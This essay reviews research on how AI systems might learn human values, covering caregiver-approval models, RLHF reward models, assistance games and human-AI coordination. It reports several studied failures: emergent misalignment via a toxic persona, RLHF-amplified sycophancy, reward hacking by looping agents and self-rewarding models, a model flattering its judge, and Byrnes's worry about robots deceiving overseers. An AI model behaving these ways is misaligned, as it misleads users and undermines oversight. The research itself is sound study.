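Wynn and colleagues describe representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values. The taxi driver example shows why it can't be sufficient. If someone reverses the rewards, so that stealing earns 90 and buying coffee earns 10, a learner that uses people's similarity judgements predicts a reward of (80 × 90 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 74 for refusing to pay the driver, instead of 26. It has the same concepts as before and generalises just as well, but it now predicts high rewards for harmful actions. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use human-like representations to teach a machine harmful values.

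Their experiments can't separate knowing human values from acting on them, because people's ratings are also the agent's reward. An agent that has learned the ratings will act on them automatically. The other experiments don't separate the two either. Rane and colleagues' learner infers where Alice would like to go but has no reason to help her get there, and Muttenthaler and colleagues' models only judge pictures. A machine that knows human values would still need a motive to act on them, and one proposal is that approval could become a lasting motive.

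People can apparently understand a value without being motivated to act on it. *Rational, emotional, or both* describes the view that people with psychopathic traits may be able to tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. Psychologists disagree about this, and *Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study suggesting that such people differ from others both in what they think society considers acceptable and in what they personally accept.

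Language models provide more direct evidence. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, with each option expressing a different value. Given the name of a value, four models picked the option that fitted it best 88.7% of the time on average, so they could clearly identify the values. But across ten models, the values they endorsed in a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ones they favoured in the advice questions.

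That gap is less serious than it sounds, because the figure for 47 people was only 0.41. Someone may also value tradition in general and still find it irrelevant to most questions about careers or money. Choosing an option on a test also isn't the same as acting. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer to behaviour by comparing the values models state with the dialogue they write. It found a gap even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

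The best evidence that a model can keep its concepts while its behaviour changes comes from cases where training makes it behave badly. Researchers had found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced this mainly to a pattern of internal activity that represents a toxic persona. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. The model had probably kept its knowledge of human morality, since a few hundred examples seem too few to relearn it.

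*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found an internal pattern linked to misaligned answers in a well-behaved model before any bad training. Blocking the pattern during training on bad examples reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4% without any bad training. The well-behaved model could therefore already represent a bad character, as anyone who understands villains can, and its behaviour depended on whether that representation was active.

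Neither experiment measured how closely the models' similarity judgements matched people's before and after the change. That measurement would be a simple way to test whether a model can keep human-like representations while it stops behaving as people would want.

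## Learning values from a caregiver's approval

Parents try to get children to care about sharing and honesty as well as understand them, and they often succeed. A child who first shared toys for praise may go on sharing when nobody is watching. This is puzzling if children learn from rewards, because a habit that depends on praise should fade when praise stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that children learn to predict their caregiver's approval, and that the prediction then becomes a reward itself. They tested the idea with simulated agents.

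### A reward that outlasts the caregiver

Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each episode lasts up to 20 steps. Turning is free, moving forward costs 0.045 points, and a caregiver gives the agent 0.4 points for reaching the green square. The agent's total reward on each step is

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only the cost of moving. R_s is the caregiver's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. R_i is the internal reward, which an ordinary agent lacks. It comes about like this:

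1. While the caregiver is present, the agent learns from the caregiver's rewards and stores a record of them.
2. A second neural network trains on these records to predict the reward for any action in any situation. Most actions earn nothing, so the training data are balanced to include enough of the ones that do.
3. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of the caregiver's rewards, and the agent goes on learning from them.

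The predictor trains only on events that happened while the caregiver was present. If it also trained on later visits to the green square, which earn no approval, it would soon stop predicting approval there. The model therefore works only if the agent can distinguish an absent caregiver from one who has stopped caring.

Suppose the green square is four moves away. With the caregiver present, going there earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 points. Without the caregiver, the same trip loses 0.18, so the agent does better by staying put. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, an ordinary agent quickly stopped going to the green square. An agent with the predictor did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

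The predictor also helped agents learn in new situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. Agents that spent another 6,000 episodes learning from their own predictions did better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05). The agents learning from their own predictions didn't differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's rewards (p = 0.32), but with ten runs of each kind, a small difference could easily go undetected.

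Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's explanation is that predicting a reward is easier than earning it. The agent has to plan a whole route, while the predictor evaluates only one action at a time. But the test was easy for the predictor, because the green square looks the same however many obstacles surround it. Recognising honesty or fairness in an unfamiliar situation is much harder.

In another experiment, a boulder blocked a second player's way to the green square, and only the agent could move it. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the second player reached the square. After the caregiver left, agents with the predictor kept clearing the way in new grids, while ordinary agents stopped helping.

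Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they help someone. But the agent only needs to predict a reward when the other player reaches the square, and doesn't need to care about that player. The same mechanism could presumably preserve a habit of blocking the other player if the caregiver had rewarded that.

### When the predictions are wrong

The agent also did badly when its predictor had too little training. With a twelfth of the usual data, its internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer green squares. Some agents learned to go around in loops. A small error can be enough to cause this. If the predictor wrongly gave 0.05 points for turning on the spot, 20 turns would earn 1 point, as much as two and a half visits to the green square. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward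 was for.

More time with the caregiver makes such errors rarer, but it also costs the caregiver effort and delays the learner's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to leave when one more reward would bring less benefit than it costs:

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

Here n is the number of rewards so far, B is the benefit of a predictor trained on n rewards, and C is the cost of providing them. But a learner can't easily know B, because it depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think cultural evolution could have settled roughly how long childhood should last.

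More praise doesn't help if the learner misunderstands what the praise is for. A caregiver would naturally praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, since its part is then over, and the agent would learn that moving boulders is the goal. To avoid this, the agent would have to consider why the caregiver approved, much as children consider why a teacher chose an example.

### Reward models for chatbots

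Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, also replaces people with a learned predictor. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. If one answer scores a point more than another, the model predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

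P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(k × r(answer))

where k sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

The resemblance to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent is close, as they point out. But their agent keeps its predictor and goes on learning from it, whereas developers usually use a reward model only during training. A chatbot keeps the behavior it learned from raters after they leave because it is no longer learning, which makes it more like the agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left.

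A reward model can also be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study what happens when raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreeing scores 1 point more than correcting it. After training, it will agree 40% of the time with k = 1 and 83% of the time with k = 3. The reward model predicts the raters correctly, so hiring more raters of the same kind would only teach it their bias more precisely.

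To see how common this is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each one, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Because the language model was explicitly told to agree or disagree, the percentages are a better measure of the reward models than of how often a chatbot would flatter someone unprompted.

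Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the chatbot when it agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in agreement while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. But this method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a chatbot in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

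Language models can also exploit rewards that they produce themselves, which is closer to what happened to the agent going around in loops. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded it for every answer that matched the most common one. At first, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On one large set of training problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. It earned the full reward because its answers always matched each other.

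Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by testing the model on a few problems with known answers and stopping training in time. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports steadier training when the reward doesn't come directly from the model being trained. Separating the reward from the model can't be enough by itself, since Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had a separate predictor and still exploited it.

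*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a cruder trick. A language model was being trained to predict what an agent would observe next, with another model as the judge, and it could raise its score by adding praise for its own predictions. Part of the remedy was to base some of the reward on fixed rules that the judge couldn't influence. Such rules are useful when there is a right answer to check, but with kindness or tact there often isn't one.

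### The argument from upbringing

Some AI safety researchers hope to learn more from upbringing than how to build a better reward model. They point out that many people grow up to be honest and trustworthy, so some learning process must be able to produce these traits. If we understood that process, we might be able to reproduce it in machines. According to Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, the equivalent of about four people work on this agenda full time. The researchers also want machines to learn self-maintenance and corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction.

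One part of the agenda is the Human Inductive Bias Project, for which Félix Dorn wrote a plan. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a $10,000 grant to Ka Wang Pang under the same name. Pang's *Investigating intersection between mathematical models of human and machine learning* explains that the work compares deep learning with human learning using Karl Friston's free energy principle, the theory that brains work to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Pang has finished that project and is continuing the research on a fellowship.

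So far, this agenda has produced more evidence about perception than about character. Shallow Review lists Muttenthaler and colleagues' vision models among the agenda's results, but those models learned which pictures people find similar, which is very different from learning to be honest.

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, focuses on the rewards that drive human learning. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly inborn part that gives the learning part its rewards and goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also describes this division as promising for AI safety. The two inborn rewards that matter most here are sympathy reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and approval reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy with *you*.

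Byrnes's essay *Social drives 2* gives a different answer to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's question. On this account, imagining that someone you admire would approve gives you a little of the pleasure of real approval. People do this perhaps thousands of times a day, and often call the feeling pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them even when alone. This would also explain why some teenagers stop caring what their parents think and start copying 17-year-olds, because what they take pride in depends on whom they admire now. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent would need new rewards from the 17-year-olds to change in this way.

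Byrnes's theory is speculative because it depends on groups of brain cells that, as Byrnes says, nobody has yet identified. But it raises a problem for any plan to bring up a machine by rewarding it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be *noticed* following the rules, and to deceive people when that works better. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments can't test this prediction, because their agent had no way to fool its caregiver.

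### What children bring with them

One objection to raising machines like children is that children aren't blank slates. Responding to *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, Byrnes notes that children play together because they have a drive to play, and that a loving family would have little effect on a rock. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated agent also had a social drive, because they included the caregiver's approval in its reward.

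It is less clear how much a designer would have to build in. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people get their special mental machinery for rules from their culture rather than inheriting it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval can pass on norms simply by working as reward and punishment. If either is right, a machine may not need a built-in sense of right and wrong, though it would still need some reason to care about approval.

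Upbringing also seems to explain less about people's characters than parents might think. Byrnes draws on heritability studies to attribute most personality differences between adults in the same culture to differences in their inborn drives. Even if a painful childhood event shaped someone, it may not have been decisive, since a child prone to such injuries might have suffered a similar one in another family.

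People could still learn a lot from those around them. A lesson that everyone in a country learns can't explain how they differ from each other. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's evidence for learning comes from differences between cultures, such as whether people enjoy spicy food. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that a good upbringing could have quite different results in a machine with different drives.

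The objection I find hardest to answer is that ordinary people, with all the usual drives and a decent upbringing, still lie and seek power. The desire for approval is part of the reason. According to Byrnes, it makes people helpful, but it also makes them take credit, hide mistakes and flatter the powerful. Much good behaviour may also depend on the chance of getting caught, and people might not be able to catch a machine far more capable than they are.

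Some people are honest even when a lie would please everyone and nobody would find out, because they take pride in being honest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues both sides of whether this kind of motive could survive a large difference in power, and concludes that it could, but only under the right conditions, which nobody has worked out yet.

The main reply to these objections is that designers can choose a machine's rewards, while parents can't choose their child's innate drives. *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes Byrnes's plan to work out how human social drives work and build something inspired by them into a machine. A designer could, for example, leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and choose whose approval the machine cares about. Sympathy would need to be balanced by other motives, because a machine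 that cared only about making people feel good might put everyone on heroin. Byrnes hopes that pride in honesty and respect for people's wishes would provide that balance.

Designers benefit from being free to choose the rewards, but they still have to know which ones to choose. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for more research on this question and says that nobody yet knows how to write approval reward as code. Even a well-chosen reward may not teach the intended lesson, as the agent going around in loops shows. Language models may already have picked up some of the effects of approval reward by imitating human writing, though researchers disagree about whether those effects would last in more powerful systems.

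The values an AI learns may not need to be very human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that we don't need AI systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued at all costs. Fairly strange motives could be safe enough, at least at intermediate levels of ability, if the system doesn't pursue its goals too hard.

Designers would also have to decide whether a machine should ever stop learning from approval. If it keeps learning, it may find ways to win approval that nobody intended. If it stops, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent did when its caregiver left, what it learned may become outdated as the world and its own understanding change. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable but leans towards continuing to learn, as people do. A machine could also treat what it has learned about people's wishes as provisional while it helps them.

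## An assistant that infers what a person is building in Minecraft

Assistance games build in this provisional attitude, because the machine's reward depends on what a person wants, which the machine never observes directly. Most experiments with such games offered only a handful of possible goals, like the four recipes in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen experiment. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks.

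### A blueprint only one player can see

The players share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. On every turn, a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them. Neither can send messages. When either player places or breaks a block, both gain a point if the building gets closer to the blueprint and lose one if it gets further away.

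The houses came from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing. Houses have floors, walls and roofs, so an assistant trained on many of them starts with a useful prior, which makes the task easier than 10⁴⁰⁰ suggests. The assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about a particular house, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

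### Why ordinary reinforcement learning barely helped

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work with a simulated person. The simulated person completed 70.8% of a house on average when working alone. With the assistant, the pair completed 71.6%, but the assistant contributed nothing.

Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% probability to a position needing a stone block and a 40% probability to it staying empty. Placing the block earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth doing, but it loses a point 40% of the time. The person's gains and losses go into the same total, which makes it even harder for the algorithm to determine which actions helped. Early in training, the assistant has learned nothing about houses and most of its blocks are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that building loses points.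 If the assistant learns to stop building as a result, it gets no more practice.

The researchers raised the assistant's share to 7.2% by rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain more of it if it stopped the person from building and placed the blocks itself.

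### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know which blocks are correct or what the person will do next, so its network has to predict both. The network remembers the session so far and has four outputs:

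- The goal: the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- The person's next action
- The value: how much reward is still to come
- The policy: which of the assistant's own actions look promising

Before each move, the assistant runs a number of simulations, 100 during training. Each one goes like this:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring those that the policy recommends or that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
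2. Draw an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. Work out where the blocks would be and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the predicted value in place of everything that would follow.
5. Add the result to the running average for each action along the way.

The assistant then tends to pick the action it simulated most often.

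Training the predictions separately avoids PPO's problem. After a practice session, the true house provides the correct answer for all 1,100 positions, so the network learns about houses even if the assistant never earned a point. With the same simulated person, the new assistant built 27% of the house, and the person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200. The assistant contributed nothing without memory, but it did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage didn't come merely from computing more during play.

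When Laidlaw and colleagues added goal prediction to the best PPO assistant, however, its share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Prediction seems to have helped only when the assistant could plan with it.

### What one broken block tells the assistant

In one example, the assistant builds the walls too tall. The person breaks a single block, and the assistant removes the other blocks that are too high.

With some invented numbers, suppose the assistant starts out 80% sure that the walls should be four blocks high and gives three blocks the other 20%. Each block in the fourth row earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so it builds the row. Then the person breaks one of those blocks. Suppose people in this situation break a correct block 1% of the time, by accident, and a wrong one 20% of the time, since they often have something more urgent to do. The probability that the walls should be three blocks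 high is now

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

Breaking another block in the row would earn 0.83 − 0.17, or about 0.67 points on average, so the assistant removes them all.

The network learns to predict houses from simulated sessions instead of carrying out this calculation. The most accurate predictions are the ones Bayes' rule would give, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated person as the human model. Since the network predicts each position separately, it also has to learn from the training houses that the blocks along the top of a wall usually belong together.

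The result depends heavily on the assistant's model of the person. If people broke correct blocks 10% of the time, the same action would raise the probability of three-block walls to only 33%, and the assistant should leave the row alone.

### Choosing a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people of three kinds. Two were reward-based and had learned to build from the blueprint as efficiently as possible, though one made some random errors. Others imitated recordings of five real people building houses in 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The third kind, called piKL, combined imitation with search. It looked ahead for actions that would complete the blueprint but favoured those that were likely under the imitation model.

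The table shows the best imitation model and the piKL model based on it. Prediction error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to a real person's next action. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and an error of 12 to about one in 160,000.

| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
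|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models nearly finished the house in the time it took people to build less than half. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. Adding search to imitation brought it up to human speed with little loss of accuracy. This match is partly due to tuning, since other settings of the same model built 36% or 60% of the house in five minutes.

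The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated people, then tested every assistant with all eight. Training with the piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and training with the reward-based models produced the worst. Only one of these assistants played with real people, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of human model matters when an assistant works with them.

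The piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never chooses an action in order to inform the assistant. It may have learned some teaching behavior from the sessions with a helper, but it mostly behaves like a literal person. Milli and Dragan rank wrongly assuming a literal person as a safer mistake than wrongly assuming a person who teaches.

### Partners that have never played with people

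Experiments with real people in another game show the harm a poor model of humans can do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an agent expecting perfect play can only benefit from an opponent's mistakes in a competitive game, but can be hurt by a partner's mistakes in a cooperative one. In their example, an agent makes a move that will earn both players 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

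They tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. Agents that had practised only with themselves or with similar agents scored very well together but developed rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk around in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

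Another agent practised with a model that imitated recordings of people. In a study with 60 participants, it scored higher than the other agents in three of five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. But a human model can also hurt an agent's performance. A planning agent that did well with an exact model of its simulated partner got stuck in loops when the model was slightly different.

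Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that practice in a wide enough range of situations might work as well as human data, and later research supports this. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many different simulated partners. Fictitious Co-Play did well with people, according to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022).

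Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchens instead, training an agent only with itself in randomly generated kitchens. With 80 people in two kitchens new to it, the agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play. It scored lower than the best method trained in those two kitchens, though people tended to rate it as the better partner. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and kitchens and trained the agent to predict what would happen next, as Ndousse and colleagues had. With 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods, including Jha and colleagues'.

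So an agent can learn to cooperate with people without human data, provided that it doesn't practise only with itself in one kitchen. But these agents had an easier task than the Minecraft assistant, because they were given the goal that everyone was supposed to have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make but some people prefer to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ruined these people's soup by adding onions.

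Yu and colleagues therefore gave some of the practice partners random hidden preferences. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, their agent scored 278 points, while the other agents scored 23 or less. In their study with real people, it was also the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some. Practice partners need to differ in what they want as well as in how they move, as they do in an assistance game.

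### How much the Minecraft assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two that learned by imitation. One worked like the autocomplete in a code editor. It had learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted when it was confident. The other started from that network and trained further on recordings of the experienced player helping people. These are the results with the piKL person, who this time completed 90% of the house alone:

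| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions, compared with about 5 for the others.

Sixteen real people then built the same house five times each. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated a helper, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They found several aspects of AssistanceZero's play less impressive than an expert's, but singled out its ability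 to learn from corrections for praise.

The imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline because it had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated turns. Practice alone doesn't explain AssistanceZero's advantage, since the assistant trained with PPO also had millions of turns and barely helped. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage over imitation came from the assistance game and how much came from more experience.

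Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but did not fully compare the two, so whether an assistance game produces a better Minecraft assistant remains untested. They argue that RLHF would be hard to apply in Minecraft because raters would have to judge whether, say, moving left was more helpful than moving up. Raters could perhaps compare longer clips instead.

### Replacing blocks with messages

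They also suggest training language models this way, with messages in place of building actions and a written task description in place of the blueprint. One language model would play the person and see the description, while the assistant would have to work out the task from the conversation. Another model, which also knew the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it.

An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less from deception, because a judge that could run hidden tests could detect broken code even if the simulated person believed it worked. On tasks without such tests, though, the assistant might learn to fool the judge, because a language model's opinion is much less reliable than the exact blueprint used to calculate the Minecraft reward.

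Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tried a very similar setup. They trained copies of a small language model that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. The user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant didn't. In a study with 283 people, an assistant that practised with a language model told to act like a user beat the original model only 51% of the time. One that practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

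Much as in Overcooked, the assistant got better at pleasing its unrealistic practice partner, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. On a separate test based on real conversations, more than doubling the size of the role-playing model changed the assistant's win rate over the original only from 60% to 63%, while using a larger simulator trained on real messages raised it from 68% to 75%. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no clear difference to maths or coding.

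Other researchers are giving simulated users a larger role. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes for the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that rate the assistant after every turn. Using such ratings as the reward would remove part of the protection against deception, because an assistant would again score well if it fooled the simulated user.

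Even an assistant with a reason to ask may not know what to ask. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated customers and replaced about 40% of their sentences with "[inaudible]". This reduced the share of retail tasks completed by a model trained with fully informative customers from 54% to 41%. Training with the incomplete messages didn't reliably help. A prompt that made the assistant ask five times as often after a message with missing parts didn't reliably help either, because the assistant still couldn't tell which details it lacked.

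Bao and colleagues had more success when the assistant wrote down what the task required, what was missing and how it was trying to find out. As in Minecraft, a single reward for a long interaction had made it hard to learn which actions helped. They used the notes to compare actions taken in the same situation, so training could reward a useful question separately from the rest of the conversation. On booking tasks with incomplete messages, this raised a smaller model's success rate from 72% to 77%.

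### When the blueprint changes

The person in Minecraft wants the same house from beginning to end, but people asking for help often don't know exactly what they want yet. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for 12 and later adds that it can't contain dairy. They extend assistance games to a set of written goals that can grow, shrink or change during a conversation. Their method uses a language model to propose goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest.

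They tested it on grocery shopping, household tasks and coding, mostly with simulated users and language models as judges. In every area, at least one version of the method did as well as or better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly, at a somewhat higher cost. Picking the best version in each area makes the method look stronger than it would to someone who had to choose a version in advance.

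A smaller test suggests that the difficulty lies in coming up with the candidate goals. When the right answer to a multiple-choice question was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs always found it, while asking a language model directly worked about 60% of the time. When the language model had to come up with the candidates, comparing them in pairs was right only 33% of the time, no better than the simpler methods. The Minecraft assistant did not have this problem because its network could represent every possible house.

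When a person's goals can change, the assistant may also be able to influence them. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied, so it could earn more by steering the person towards goals that are easy to satisfy. For example, it might steer someone shopping for a cake towards a packet mix.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes they want, without inferring a reward function. The assistant also learns to step aside for important decisions. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them more often.

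## Whether large language models already learn as people do

The Minecraft assistant practised on houses much like the one it would later help build. Large language models often have to help with tasks nobody prepared them for, and their designers gave them no explicit model of objects, goals or teachers. If these models already learn as people do, designers may not need most of the methods researchers have used to make machines more human-like.

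The answer depends on which aspect of learning one compares. A model might become as good as a person at picking up unfamiliar tasks but need far more data to do so. It might match people on both counts and still misjudge what the particular person using it wants. People who argue about language models often treat ability, data and understanding of the user as one question, although evidence about one may not bear on the others.

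### The case against building assumptions in

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton describes a mistake that AI researchers kept making. They built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Then progress slowed, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook these programs. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that relied on human understanding of the game, and in speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in general methods of search and learning and let the machine discover the rest.

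Three years earlier, Lake and colleagues had argued that machines need human-like knowledge of objects and agents to learn from few examples. Both views can be right if a machine can acquire that knowledge from data before it starts a new task. Language models seem to do something like this with grammar.

"The boy who is smiling is happy" becomes the question "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner that has seen only simple sentences, such as "The boy is happy", can't tell whether to move the first "is" or the one that belongs to the main clause. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes how older networks learned to move the first one, while language models with a more realistic training objective learned the correct rule from the same data. Language models also form abstract representations of grammar that carry over from one language to another.

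However, text is unusual data because people wrote it. Kumar and colleagues used people's descriptions of patterns to give a small network a more human bias, and a language model trains on billions of descriptions. Its success is therefore good evidence that nobody has to program human-like assumptions by hand, but weaker evidence that a machine can do without them. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites Sutton himself, along with David Silver, for the worry that language models can't get beyond what people already know unless they interact with the world.

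### Networks with soft biases

Futrell and Mahowald, both linguists, think learners' inductive biases can be softer than many in their field expected, but they don't think language models show that learners need none. A hard constraint gives some grammars a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence could make the learner accept them, whereas a soft bias only makes them unlikely at first. If a learner gives a strange rule a prior probability of 1% and then sees data that are 10,000 times as probable under that rule as under the alternative, it should become 99% sure of the rule.

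According to Futrell and Mahowald, the biases of large networks resemble soft priors of this kind. Some may be specific to language, while others are useful for many tasks. For example, networks learn more easily from sequences in which the parts that predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

Futrell and Mahowald's article replies to 25 commentaries, and some critics deny that the distinction between hard and soft biases means much. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz point out that every learner has hard limits, because it can consider only a fixed set of hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but find it trivial. They say theorists were surprised that, in large networks, these limits matter less than preferences among the hypotheses those limits allow.

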